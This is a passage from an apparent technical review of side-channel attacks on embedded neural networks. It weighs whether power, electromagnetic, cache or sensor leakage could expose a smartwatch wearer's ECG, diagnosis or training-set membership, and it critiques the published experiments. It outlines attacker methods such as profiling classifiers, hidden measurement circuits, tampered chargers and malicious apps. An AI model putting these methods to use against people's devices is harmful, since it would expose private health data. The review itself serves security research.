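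With templates from 300 digits, the attack recovered 200 others. The separate network read 89.8% of these correctly with the smaller window and 79% with the larger one. These results depended on the overlap. When Wei and colleagues instead averaged the possible values for each pixel, the average error rose only from 1.65 to 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the share of digits read correctly fell from 89.8% to 15%. A recovered image can therefore have a small average error and still lack the details needed to recognize the digit.

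*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* and Maji and colleagues both classify this attack as requiring the network's weights. But the 2018 paper assumes only that the attacker knows the structure of the first layer and the size of the picture. The silhouette attack does not use the weights, and the templates capture the weights' effect on power consumption without revealing their values.

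Wei and colleagues also tried both attacks on one mammogram, with the templates made from digits. The silhouette showed the outline of the breast. The template attack added some shading, which became lighter towards the centre, as in the original. An attacker could tell which part of the body the picture showed, but the recovered image missed some details.

The method depends on the line buffer, and the network in the experiment was a binary one. More recently, in *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from a commercial chip, Google's Coral Edge TPU, using its electromagnetic emissions. The Coral is a low-power accelerator for neural networks. It is not a watch processor, but it is closer to one than an accelerator that researchers have built on a test board.

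### Colour pictures from a sensor inside the chip

Other researchers don't use an oscilloscope. They assume that two customers of a cloud service share one FPGA, each with their own circuits on it. The attacker is one of these customers, and builds a voltage sensor from their share of the chip to monitor the other customer's neural network.

The sensor is a long chain of logic gates. A signal travels through the chain more slowly when the supply voltage drops, and the voltage drops slightly whenever the neighbouring circuit draws more current. The attacker gets a power trace without touching the chip by recording how far the signal travels in a fixed time.

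Moini, Tian and colleagues used such a sensor to recover MNIST digits from a binary neural network (*Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*, 2021). The best recovered picture had a normalised cross-correlation of 75% with the original. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists later attacks on FPGA accelerators, including one that uses a generative neural network to turn the traces into pictures.

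In October 2026, Etim, Erol and Szefer moved from small grey digits to 224-by-224-pixel colour photographs in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*. The victim's circuit used one set of first-layer weights from VGG-19, an image network.

The attacker can recover real colours if the circuit processes the red, green and blue parts of the photograph one after another, because each part then has its own trace. If the circuit processes them together, the trace yields only a grey picture, to which Etim and colleagues then added colour using a neural network.

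The reconstructions scored 0.420 on structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical pictures. Shrinking a photograph to the resolution of the layer's output and enlarging it again gave an average score of 0.781, so no attack at this resolution could score higher than that. Adding colour to the grey pictures made them look more convincing but did not change the average score, because the network made up the colours.

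A second attack recovered only the Hamming weight of each pixel, which has nine possible values, compared with 256 for the pixel itself. Neural networks can still recognize many images from these weights. In a software test with 50,000 photographs and 1,000 categories, networks trained on Hamming-weight pictures named the right category for 59% to 74% of the photographs, depending on the network.

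The test with real measurements was much smaller, using nine photographs. Each of the six high-contrast photographs was classified correctly by at least one of the attacker's networks, but none of the networks recognised any of the three low-contrast ones. In separate tests with simple patterns, smooth transitions from black to white were reconstructed as bands of grey, and fine checkerboards were reconstructed less accurately than coarse ones.

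Etim and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and the laboratory conditions favored the attack. They slowed the victim's circuit to 25 megahertz, amplified its power signal and ran nothing else on the chip. The sensor's memory could hold only half a picture, so the attack needed two runs per photograph, although more memory could reduce that to one. The scenario is also still partly hypothetical, since Amazon, for example, still gives each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time.

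Such a sensor has no obvious counterpart in a watch. An attacker can create new circuits on an FPGA by loading a file, but the circuits of an ordinary watch processor are fixed at the factory. A malicious app can run instructions on the processor, but it can't build a chain of gates on the supply lines. Someone would have to add the sensor during manufacturing or hide it in the watch later, as in Maji and colleagues' scenario with a small malicious circuit. An app might read a voltage or power value that the watch already makes available, but that reading could replace the sensor only if it tracked changes in current during individual multiplications.

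### From pictures to an ECG

These experiments recovered pictures and single numbers, so any conclusion about an ECG is an extrapolation. In *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) warn that current attacks depend heavily on the platform. A result from an ATmega328P or an FPGA may not carry over to a watch chip, whatever signal it processes.

In some ways an ECG should be easier to recover than a picture. When a window of three samples moves forward by one, the change involves four samples, compared with 12 pixels for a picture. Four 8-bit samples have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, whereas 12 pixels have about 8 × 10²⁸. An attacker who already knows the previous three samples has only 256 values to try for the next one. The attacker can also reject implausible jumps between neighbouring samples.

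The earlier example has 48 multiplications, more than the 20 that Batina and colleagues needed. This suggests that even a modest first layer could be large enough for the attack if the microcontroller does the multiplications one after another and leaks as strongly as theirs. The comparison is weak evidence about a modern watch processor, which is likely to be noisier and may do several multiplications at once.

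The silhouette attack also has a rough equivalent for ECGs. An ECG is nearly flat between heartbeats, so fewer bits should flip then than during the tall R peaks. As with skipped zeros, an attacker who could see only this difference might learn when each heartbeat occurred. That would reveal the heart rate and whether the rhythm was regular, but not the shape of the beats. However, real recordings contain muscle noise and slow drift, while the background of an MNIST digit is perfectly black. Small changes around zero can also flip many bits at once.

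Fine detail is likely to be the hardest part to reconstruct. Etim and colleagues' sensor recovered strong contrasts well and smooth gradients badly. An ECG's R peak is a strong contrast, while the smaller waves on either side rise and fall gently. Doctors use those waves and the level of the line between them to diagnose many conditions. A reconstruction could therefore show convincing heartbeats but be useless for a diagnosis that depends on a small shift in that line.

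An attacker could try to fill in the missing detail with a network trained on other people's ECGs. But the network might invent detail, as happened with the colours in the photographs. It might draw a normal small wave because most ECGs have one, even if the wearer's does not. With no original for comparison, the attacker might not notice the error.

Each heartbeat occurs only once, but successive beats from the same person often look much alike, which could help the attacker. A 30-second recording at 70 beats a minute contains 35 beats. If the attacker lined up 35 rough reconstructions and averaged them, random errors would shrink about sixfold. Errors that recur in every beat, such as a consistent confusion between 6 and 12, would remain. Averaging would also blur the occasional abnormal beat, which may be what the wearer was recording the ECG to find.

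## Inferring a diagnosis, a private attribute or training membership

An attacker can learn whether the wearer has an irregular heart rhythm without reconstructing the ECG. They record power traces from a watch while it processes ECGs with known diagnoses, and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. The classifier then labels a new trace with a diagnosis such as "arrhythmia".

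### Training a classifier on traces

This is a profiling attack, so it starts with a copy of the target device. The attacker feeds the copy many ECGs, perhaps from a research database that includes doctors' diagnoses, and records a power trace of each inference. They label each trace with either the true diagnosis or the watch's output, which differ when the watch makes a mistake.

A power trace of a whole inference can contain millions of samples, most of which may be unrelated to the diagnosis. To find the useful parts, the attacker groups the traces by label and compares the groups at every instant, for example with the statistics of a leakage test. They train the classifier on the stretches where the groups differ most, holding back some traces to check its accuracy. They then record the power consumption of the wearer's watch, cut out the same stretches and run the classifier on them.

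A template for a byte with six 1s describes one value at one moment. A classifier that infers a diagnosis instead has to learn what the power traces for a disorder have in common, even though two ECGs of that disorder may not share any samples. However, the attacker doesn't need the network's weights or a model of how the chip leaks.

The end of the inference is a promising place to look because the network picks its answer there. Suppose it has calculated one sum each for normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and inconclusive, in that order. A simple program stores the first sum as the largest so far, then compares each of the other two with the stored value and overwrites that value if the new sum is larger.

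| Largest sum | At the second sum | At the third sum |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm | no overwrite | no overwrite |
| Atrial fibrillation | overwrite | no overwrite |
| Inconclusive | overwrite if it exceeds the first sum | overwrite |

The position of the last overwrite identifies the answer. Overwriting a value flips bits and may take extra time, so it can affect the power trace.

### Image classes on an FPGA board and a Raspberry Pi

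In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers often want only a private attribute, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. In their main experiments, they tried to infer a less sensitive attribute, namely which of ten classes (such as "dog" or a particular digit) an image belonged to.

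They tested an FPGA board running a commercial accelerator whose design is confidential, and a Raspberry Pi 3 B, a small computer, running its normal Linux operating system. They held a probe over a capacitor on each board and recorded the electromagnetic emission once per image, without averaging or aligning the traces. For the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they collected 10,000 traces per network. They used 90% to develop the attack classifier, a four-layer convolutional network, and the rest to test it.

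| Device | Network | Images | Network's own accuracy | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | MLP | MNIST | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| FPGA | LeNet5 | MNIST | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| FPGA | CNN3 | MNIST | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | MNIST | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| FPGA | MLP | CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | ImageNet-10 | 58.1% | 64.5% |
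| Raspberry Pi | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% |

Every network leaked the class of its input, since the attack did better than random guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. The attack could also learn to predict the network's answer instead of the true class. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's accuracy from 89.4% to 92.7%, but for the MLP (a simple network without convolutions), accuracy fell from 54.7% to 41.0%.

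The Raspberry Pi result needs some caution because the attack named the right class far more often than the network did. This is possible, since a trace can contain information that the network fails to use, but it is surprising for a small classifier trained on about 9,000 traces. Another explanation would be that Liu and colleagues recorded the traces for the images one class at a time, so that slow changes in temperature or background noise revealed the class. They do not describe the recording order.

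They ran one control that counts against such an artefact, though only for CNN3 on MNIST. The attack could no longer recognise the digits when they replaced the trained network with an untrained one. This also suggests that the classifier was not simply picking up the image as it travelled to the accelerator. A leakage test on LeNet5 exceeded the usual threshold of 4.5 near the first convolution, and an analysis of the attack classifier for CNN3 pointed to the same layer. An untrained first layer multiplies the same pixels, but its random weights don't pick out the features that distinguish the digits.

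The attack required a lot of profiling, though no pixel-by-pixel analysis. Recording took between 2 and 30 hours for each combination of network and image set. For LeNet5 on MNIST, 5,000 profiling traces were enough for 70% accuracy. The researchers slowed the Raspberry Pi's processor to 600 megahertz to suit their oscilloscope, used one of its pins as a trigger, and ran one inference at a time. In their motivating scenario, an attacker hides an antenna near a locked phone that is labelling its owner's photographs, but they did not test a phone.

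They also tested a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5. Longer answers produced longer traces, and a leakage test distinguished two tokens (the pieces of words that such models produce one at a time). *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used electromagnetic traces to extract output tokens and users' prompts. If a wearable ran a language model to answer health questions, its traces might reveal those questions.

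For some networks, an attacker may need only the duration of an inference, not a detailed trace. *Whispering MLaaS* (2023) measured only how long networks took to classify CIFAR images on Intel processors, and the times differed between most pairs of classes. The main cause was max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and took more or less time depending on those values. Networks for ECGs often use max pooling too, but a constant-time version removes this leak.

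### Using the classifier on a different device

A real attacker trains the classifier on one device and uses it on another. Liu and colleagues tested an easier case, in which they dismantled and rebuilt the measurement setup between profiling and attack. The accuracy for CNN3 on MNIST fell from 84.4% to 80.0%. The attack therefore still works after small changes in probe position, but the test did not include a second board, whose chip and components would differ slightly from those of the first.

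In a follow-up from the same group, *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) show how specialised such a classifier can be. They call this type of leak semantic leakage because the attacker learns what the data mean instead of their exact values. They put four versions of one CIFAR-10 network on the FPGA board. The versions gave the same answers but used different types of circuit for storage and arithmetic. A classifier trained on traces from one version recognised that version's images 35% to 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the other versions dropped to around the 10% expected from guessing, and reached only about 15% for the best pair of training and test versions.

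An attacker would therefore need a watch with the same chip and probably the same software version. A software update that rearranges the network's calculations might force the attacker to repeat the profiling, but none of these studies tested this.

Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues also varied how much work the chip does at once. The fastest version processed 3,144 images a second, and the classifier identified the class from its trace with 50.2% accuracy. The slowest version spread the same work over more clock cycles and processed 241 images a second, and accuracy fell to 26.6%. The slowest version also emitted a weaker, noisier signal, and this classifier relied on the overall shape of the trace. Horizontal analysis instead separates individual multiplications, which works best when they happen one after another. A slower design could therefore leak less to this classifier but more to horizontal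 analysis.

### A microcontroller and real watches

Neither an FPGA board nor a Raspberry Pi closely resembles a watch. Sanjaya and Mishra used a somewhat closer match, an STM32F3 microcontroller with a Cortex-M4 processor. As part of their work on training membership, they trained a classifier to predict a network's output from its power trace. With ten image classes, it was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always guessing the most common output. The network's output was among the classifier's top two guesses in 87.2% of cases. Each trace was an average of five runs on the same image, but an attacker cannot record five runs on the same heartbeat.

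*MagWatch* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a phone's magnetic sensor to identify which app a wearer had just opened on commercial smartwatches, including two Apple models, a Xiaomi and a Huawei. The sensor took one reading every 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to recognise an app but far too slow to follow a neural network's multiplications. On an Apple Watch Ultra 2, the system distinguished 16 apps with an average accuracy above 90%.

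The health apps were among the harder ones to tell apart. The system tended to confuse the heart-rate app with the fitness app, probably because both use the heart-rate sensor. With this system, an attacker could learn that someone was checking their heart rate, which may itself be private, but not what the rate was or whether the rhythm was normal.

The high accuracy also depended on the watch starting the app from scratch. When the app was already partly loaded in the background, accuracy fell from 93% to 16%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The watch lay still during the tests, with all other apps closed. The paper also reports that accuracy declined sharply at distances beyond 7.5 centimetres and was below 20% at 12.5 centimetres, although WPI's *The Privacy Risk on Your Wrist* (2026), a university news article, describes the system as accurate within about 5 inches (12.7 centimetres).

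### ECG labels from a processor's cache

In *Side Channel-Assisted Inference Leakage from Machine Learning-based ECG Classification*, Liu, Miao and colleagues inferred health labels from a side channel without measuring power. They attacked dynamic time warping, an older method that is not a neural network, running on a desktop computer with an Intel processor.

Dynamic time warping compares two ECGs that may run at slightly different speeds. A program moves through both recordings, and at each step it advances in the first, the second or both, whichever keeps the two curves closest. It then adds up the remaining differences, and a small total means the recordings are similar. The program can classify a new ECG by comparing it in this way with recordings whose diagnoses are already known.

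Comparing two normal heartbeats tends to produce a different pattern of steps than comparing a normal heartbeat with an abnormal one. To observe the steps, the attacker runs a malicious program on the same computer and uses Flush+Reload, a timing attack on the processor's cache, its small, fast memory. The program removes a piece of the victim's code from the cache, waits briefly, and then measures how long it takes to read that code again. A fast read means the victim used the code during the wait. The code for the three choices was too close together in memory to monitor separately, so the researchers monitored only the step that advances in both recordings.

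The data came from 200 short ECG recordings, 133 normal and 67 abnormal, which form 19,900 pairs. The attack classified each pair as normal, abnormal or mixed, and was right 84.0% of the time. Its accuracy was highest on abnormal pairs, at 92.3%. Always answering "mixed" would have been right 44% of the time, so the steps contained information about the diagnosis.

The 84.0% may overstate how well the attack would work on a new patient. The researchers split the pairs, rather than the recordings, into training and test sets. Each recording belongs to 199 pairs, so nearly every recording in the test set must also appear in the training set. The classifier could have learned to recognise individual recordings as well as signs of disease.

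The study shows that a program's behaviour can reveal a heart diagnosis when the program's steps depend on the signal. It provides no evidence about how much a watch's power draw reveals. The attack also requires the victim and the attacker to share a processor cache, which many simple microcontrollers don't have.

### Whether a record was in the training data

Inferring training membership requires a different experiment, because the attacker already has the record and wants to know whether the network was trained on it. The attack works because many networks tend to classify their training examples correctly and with more confidence than new ones. An ordinary membership attack measures this confidence from the network's output probabilities. Sanjaya and Mishra tried to infer membership from power draw alone.

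The researchers first trained four shadow models, networks with the same architecture as the target but with training images that the attacker chose. On each shadow model, they ran 2,000 of its training images (members) and 2,000 other images (non-members), which gave 16,000 labelled traces. They measured every image five times and averaged the recordings. The traces of members and non-members differed most near the end of the inference, when the network selects a class, so they kept only the last part of each trace. They reduced this part to 50 numbers and trained a separate classifier for each image class. In the attack, they ran a candidate image on the target network and gave its trace to the classifier for that image's class.

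The experiments used two microcontrollers, the STM32F3 and the 8-bit XMEGA. They covered four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 (both photographs), with all images shrunk to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels.

#### Two ways to score the attack

The classifier gives each candidate a score, and the attacker labels everyone above some threshold a member. Lowering the threshold finds more members but also mislabels more non-members. The ROC curve plots the share of members found against the share of non-members mislabeled at every threshold. The area under this curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen member has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

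For example, suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. They form nine pairs of one member and one non-member. The member has the higher score in seven of them, so the area is 7/9, or about 0.78.

The area under the ROC curve averages over all thresholds, including ones that would wrongly flag half of the non-members. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is more demanding. It is the share of members the attack still finds when the threshold is high enough that it wrongly flags at most 1% of non-members. Random guessing would find 1% of members.

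The table compares the results for fully connected networks on the STM32F3 with those of an attack with access to the network's output probabilities. In a fully connected network, each neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

| Images | Training / test accuracy | Area, power | Area, probabilities | Members found at 1% false positives, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 92% | 0.619 | 0.658 | 1.4% |
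| Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 83% | 0.680 | 0.680 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% / 25% | 0.796 | 0.879 | 6.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 94% / 19% | 0.907 | 0.945 | 19.7% |

The power attack's best area under the curve was 0.907, close to the 0.945 of the attack that uses the probabilities. But at a 1% false positive rate, the power attack found 19.7% of members, while the other found 39.3%. Results on the XMEGA were similar. Convolutional networks leaked less on the photographs, with areas of about 0.74 to 0.78 across the two chips.

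How likely a person flagged by the attack is to be a member depends on how likely membership was before the test. If the attacker initially saw a 50% chance that a person was in the training data, a positive result at the best case's strict threshold would raise that probability to about 95%. If the attacker instead tested a large population in which 2% of people were members, only about 29% of those flagged would be members.

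#### How far the best case carries over

The CINIC-10 network was heavily overfitted: it had memorised its training images instead of learning features that work on new ones. It classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 19% of new images. Because of this gap, an attacker who knew only whether the network had classified each image correctly, and guessed that every correctly classified image was in the training set, would have been right 86.9% of the time. The power attack was right 83.1% of the time at its ordinary threshold.

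Sanjaya and Mishra checked how much this mattered by repeating the attack with only correctly classified images. The area fell from 0.907 to 0.685. This is still better than guessing, so the traces contain information beyond whether the network was right, but the attack lost most of its advantage. When they trained MNIST networks on different numbers of images, the area was 0.794 with 200 images and 0.568 with 5,000. The attack would probably work much less well on a manufacturer's network that was trained on records from 100,000 people and checked on new patients.

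Hiding the final step would not be enough to protect an overfitted network. When the researchers removed the part of the trace in which the network picks its answer, the area under the curve for the CINIC-10 network fell only from 0.907 to 0.906, because the layers just before that step leaked enough by themselves.

The attacker must also have the candidate's record, know its correct class, and measure the target device's power while feeding it the record. On a watch, this would mean playing a stored ECG into the electrodes and getting it through the watch's filters with little change. Since they already have the ECG, the attacker would learn only that the person's data were in the training set, which is sensitive if, for example, all the records came from a heart clinic.

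ECG networks can also reveal through their software whether a person's recordings were used in training. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested networks that turn ECGs into general-purpose features for other programs. They combined results from many ten-second windows for each person. When one type of network was trained on a small set of recordings from a single source, the attack had an area under the ROC curve of 0.931 and identified 83% of the people in the training set at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. With a much larger and more varied training set, the area fell to 0.647 and the attack identified 23%.

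The strongest results are hard to interpret because the test sets were small. Many of the reported rates are simple fractions such as 5/6 and 1/3, which suggests that some tests involved only a few people. A test needs at least 100 non-members to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. The non-members also came from different databases than the members, so the attack may partly have detected differences in recording equipment rather than training membership.

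### The missing experiment on heart signals

An attacker can use power or electromagnetic traces from an ordinary chip to learn which class a network assigned to a picture, without recovering the picture itself. A heart-rhythm network also sorts its inputs into classes, usually fewer than ten, so the same attack could plausibly work on it. But none of these experiments measured a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emission while a neural network classified a heart signal. The studies that recorded traces used pictures, text or apps, and those that used ECGs were done in software.

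The missing experiment would run a realistic heart-rhythm network on a watch processor and try to infer the diagnosis from one power trace per heart recording. It would need recordings from many people, with no person's recordings in both the profiling and test groups. Otherwise the classifier could identify a patient by their heartbeat and output the diagnosis it had learned for that patient, such as atrial fibrillation. The experimenters would also have to measure the traces for different diagnoses in random order, and attack a different watch from the one they profiled.

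Overall accuracy would be misleading. If 98 of 100 recordings are normal, a program that always answers "normal" is right 98% of the time and finds no illness. The share of ill people found at a low false-positive rate would be a better measure. Reporting results separately for recordings that the watch misclassifies would also show whether the trace reveals the wearer's true condition or only the watch's classification.

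A lasting condition might be easier to infer than any single heartbeat, because the attacker can combine traces from different days. If an attacker could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly from one trace 60% of the time, and the errors were independent, the majority of guesses from 101 traces would be right about 98% of the time. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, because an unusual heart signal that causes the classifier to make one error is likely to cause more. An experiment with repeated recordings of the same people could measure how much the extra traces help.

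An equivalent test of membership would use a heart-rhythm network that works well on new patients, with members' and non-members' recordings taken at the same hospital on the same equipment.

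## What access to a worn watch an attacker would need

In most power-analysis experiments, the chip sits on an open circuit board next to an oscilloscope. A watch is sealed, and it processes its wearer's heartbeat only while it is being worn, so an attacker has to measure its power consumption while it is on the wearer's moving arm.

What the attacker can learn depends largely on how often they can take a reading. The table compares rates from published attacks, assuming a processor that runs at 100 million clock cycles a second, which is modest for a smartwatch.

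| Measuring point | Readings a second | Clock cycles per reading | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe inside an opened device | 50 million | 2 | a dog's activity tracker |
| Charging cable | about 100,000 | about 1,000 | phones |
| Modified battery | 1,000 | 100,000 | phones |
| Motion and compass sensors, read by an app | 200 | 500,000 | phones |
| Magnetic sensor near the wrist | 100 | 1 million | smartwatches |
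| Current sensor, read by a program | 29 | 3.5 million | a development board |

Horizontal analysis needs at least one reading per multiplication. In the earlier example with sixteen sets of three weights, the first layer does about 518,000 multiplications for a 30-second ECG. At one multiplication per cycle, this processor would finish them in about 5 milliseconds. An app that reads a sensor 200 times a second would get a single reading in that time. The probe inside an opened device comes closest, with one reading for every two multiplications, and a faster oscilloscope could reach the required rate. The other methods in the table are at least about 1,000 times too slow.

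### Opening the device

In *A Case Study Exploring Side-Channel Attacks On Pet Wearables*, Levina, Varyukhin and colleagues (2021) held a probe one to two millimetres from the processor of a commercial dog tracker while it prepared a message for its server. The signal was much weaker with the case closed, so they took their final measurements with it open.

The paper reports recovering two fragments of the message, which contain field names, a version number and the name of a command for sending the animal's data, but none of the data. The tracker had converted this text to Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 characters, but had not encrypted it. The result is weak evidence that an attacker could recover unknown numbers, because text like this is probably the same in every message and the paper doesn't explain how bursts in the trace were converted into exact characters.

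A current smartwatch would be harder to measure than the tracker. Its processor may do many multiplications at once, which can raise the number of traces an attacker needs into the hundreds. Each heartbeat provides only one trace. Some manufacturers also seal the processor, memory and power circuits into a single package, which keeps a probe further from the chip.

Someone who has opened a watch may learn more from its memory than from its power draw. The 2017 paper *Secure Management of Low Power Fitness Trackers* considers an attacker who captures a tracker and reads its entire memory through JTAG, a connection for testing chips, and treats this as an extension of simple theft. If the manufacturer has left the connection open and the memory unencrypted, the attacker gets stored measurements without any statistical analysis.

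*A modern tale of blinkenlights* (Cauquil, 2025) describes a different way to read a watch's memory. Cauquil and a colleague at the French security company Quarkslab bought a smartwatch for €12 and extracted its firmware, the software built into the device. The watch's official app offered no firmware updates they could intercept, but it could send new watch faces over Bluetooth. They worked out the format of the watch-face files and eventually used cheap hardware to read the firmware from the data the watch sent to its screen.

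They recovered software but no health data. The watch may not have held any, since it seemed to lack the sensors needed to measure blood pressure or sleep. On a watch that runs a neural network, the firmware might contain the weights. An attacker could then skip the correlation attack on the weights and start by recovering the wearer's signal. More expensive watches may encrypt their firmware, so success on a €12 watch is weak evidence that the attack would work on them.

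An attacker can use all of these methods to study their own copy of a watch. On the wearer's watch, they could read old recordings from memory, but they couldn't use these methods to record new heartbeats, because the watch has to be taken off and opened for probing.

### Hiding a component or tampering with the charger

The attacker could record future heartbeats by hiding a measuring circuit in the watch before the wearer receives it or during a repair. Lifshits, Forte and colleagues (2018), in *Power to peep-all*, studied a version of this attack on phones, in which someone replaces the battery with one that also records power draw. They estimate that the extra circuit would use only a few milliwatts.

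Researchers measured the current between the power source and three phone models 1,000 times a second. From the recordings, they recovered up to 36% of the characters a user typed. They also identified visits to 100 popular websites with an average precision of 65%, in sessions that included other websites and games. They could detect incoming calls and photographs, and distinguish indoor photographs from outdoor ones. Most tests used a laboratory power supply for convenience, but a real battery gave similar results.

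The battery and voltage regulators therefore leave enough of the signal to show what a phone is doing, but they mostly smooth away the traces of single multiplications. To see those, the hidden circuit would have to sit between the regulator and the processor and take many millions of readings a second. At the 250 million readings a second that Maji and colleagues used in the laboratory, with one byte per reading, it would produce 250 megabytes of data every second. It would also have to fit inside a watch and detect when to record.

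The circuit then has to send the data to the attacker. Lifshits and colleagues did this by switching the phone's charging status on and off, which a web page could detect. This method sent at most one bit every two seconds. At that rate, an uncompressed 30-second ECG with 10,800 eight-bit samples would take two days to send. If the network has only three possible results, its conclusion fits into two bits and would take four seconds. A hidden radio transmitter would be faster, but other people could detect its signal.

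Some attacks may not require modifying the device. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, in *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability*, report that data-dependent power variations can leak through coupling between supply voltages. If a watch's external metal contacts leaked this way, an attacker could measure the leakage without opening the case.

A charger is easier to tamper with than a sealed watch. In *Charger-Surfing*, Cronin, Gao and colleagues (2021) measured a phone's power draw through its USB charging cable and found that it reveals where on the touchscreen an animation is playing. An attacker can use this to work out which buttons someone presses. Many watches charge wirelessly, but that may not prevent such attacks. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers inferred private information from phones on wireless chargers.

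The main problem with a tampered charger is that it would miss the measurement and any analysis the watch does straight away. An Apple Watch needs its back electrode against the wrist to take an ECG, and the optical pulse sensor needs skin contact too, but a charger covers the back of the watch. A tampered charger could be useful only against a watch that stores its recordings and analyses them later, while charging.

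### Measuring near the wrist

An attacker who can't touch the watch could hide a sensor nearby. Xu and colleagues built a small recorder for this purpose from a magnetic sensor and an Arduino Nano, a cheap circuit board. They suggest an attacker could disguise it as a power bank or a wireless mouse. In the MagWatch experiments described earlier, they instead used a phone under a desk, directly below the watch, with other electronic devices running in the room.

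MagWatch could recognise actions within an app as well as the app itself. For three apps, it distinguished three actions each:

| App | Actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat | receive a message, send one, play a voice message | 78–86% |
| Outlook | receive an email, send one, edit one | 82–86% |
| Spotify | skip a song, pause, switch devices | 90–96% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The watch's battery level made little difference. MagWatch was tested on commercial watches, which makes it more relevant to the smartwatch scenario than most laboratory attacks, but it did not recover heart rate, ECG or a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues expect watches with a cellular connection to emit stronger signals, so MagWatch may work less well on Bluetooth-only watches, which WPI says the researchers did not test.

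Even with a faster sensor in the same place, an attacker trying to follow a neural network's arithmetic would have to deal with noise from other parts of the watch, such as the screen, the radio, the satellite receiver and the pulse sensor. Their current can change at any time during the inference, by much more than the difference between two multiplications. MagWatch doesn't have this problem because different apps turn on different components, and it can use the resulting large changes in current to tell the apps apart.

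An ECG is in one respect a convenient target, because the wearer sits still for 30 seconds with a finger on the crown, perhaps resting the arm on a table, so the attacker can see when the recording starts. Xu and colleagues tested only stationary watches, and taking an ECG is one of the few everyday situations that match those conditions.

The attacker may not always have to be within a few centimetres. *Leaky Noise* mentions earlier work that detected leakage from small wireless systems at a distance of a few metres. Digital and analog circuits on the same chip usually share a power supply and sit close together, so noise from the processor can leak into the analog side. If the analog side includes a radio transmitter, the antenna may broadcast some of that noise. A watch could leak like this only if its neural network ran on the same chip as the radio, or close enough to disturb it, while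 the radio was transmitting.

### Power readings available to software

An attacker with a malicious app on the device wouldn't need physical access if the device reported its power draw. In *A Study on Power Side Channels on Mobile Devices*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2015) identified running apps, guessed password lengths and estimated a phone's location from power readings that any phone app could then obtain.

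Such readings reveal whether the processor is busy much better than they reveal the data it is processing, because each reading covers many operations. Suppose an app gets one reading for all 518,000 multiplications in the first layer. If the small differences in power between multiplications are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average varies about 700 times less than the power of a single multiplication. The difference between a busy processor and an idle one does not cancel, so the app can detect that the network is running and roughly for how long. Even a perfect reading would be only one number, which can't determine 10,800 ECG samples.

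*AmpereBleed* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) shows how much such slow readings can reveal. On a development board that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA, a program without special privileges read a built-in current sensor every 35 milliseconds. It took about 140 readings while the FPGA repeatedly ran one of 39 image-recognition networks for five seconds. From these readings, a classifier identified the network 99.7% of the time, and one second of readings was enough for 98.0%. The classifier did not recover any of the images. If a watch had such a sensor, an attacker could use a similar method to find out which health feature was running.

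Android no longer gives ordinary apps direct power readings, according to Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues (2025) in *Power-Related Side-Channel Attacks using the Android Sensor Framework*. They could still infer power use indirectly on nine phones, because the currents inside a phone slightly disturb its other sensors. In an extreme case, heavy processor use turned the needle of a compass app by about 30 degrees.

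Their best signal on one phone came from a sensor that combines magnetic and motion readings to work out the phone's orientation and updates every 5 milliseconds. The table shows how closely its readings followed three properties of the computation:

| Property | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whether the processor was busy or idle | 0.93 |
| Which instructions it was running | 0.91 |
| Which data it was processing | 0.04 |

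A correlation of 0.04 can still be useful if the secret stays the same while the attacker collects samples. Oberhuber and colleagues recovered individual bytes of an AES key, though not the whole key, from 300,000 samples. At one sample every 5 milliseconds, that takes at least 25 minutes. In a second attack, a malicious web page read the contents of another page at 5 to 10 seconds per pixel. A pixel can stay on the screen that long, but an ECG sample may pass through the network's first layer in under a microsecond.

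Many smartwatches run a version of Android and have similar sensors, so some of this leakage may exist on watches too. But an app on the watch has simpler options, such as reading the sensors directly. The security company Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that it had logged the motion sensors of three smartwatches with a fairly simple app. An attacker might prefer the power side channel if the app had no permission to read heart data. The published rates suggest that such an app could detect when the watch was measuring the heart, but couldn't recover the measurement.

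### Health data from other devices

Mosenia (2017), in *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, recovered a health measurement from the electromagnetic emission of a commercial ambulatory blood pressure monitor. The monitor has a cuff and an electric pump, and takes repeated measurements as a patient goes about the day.

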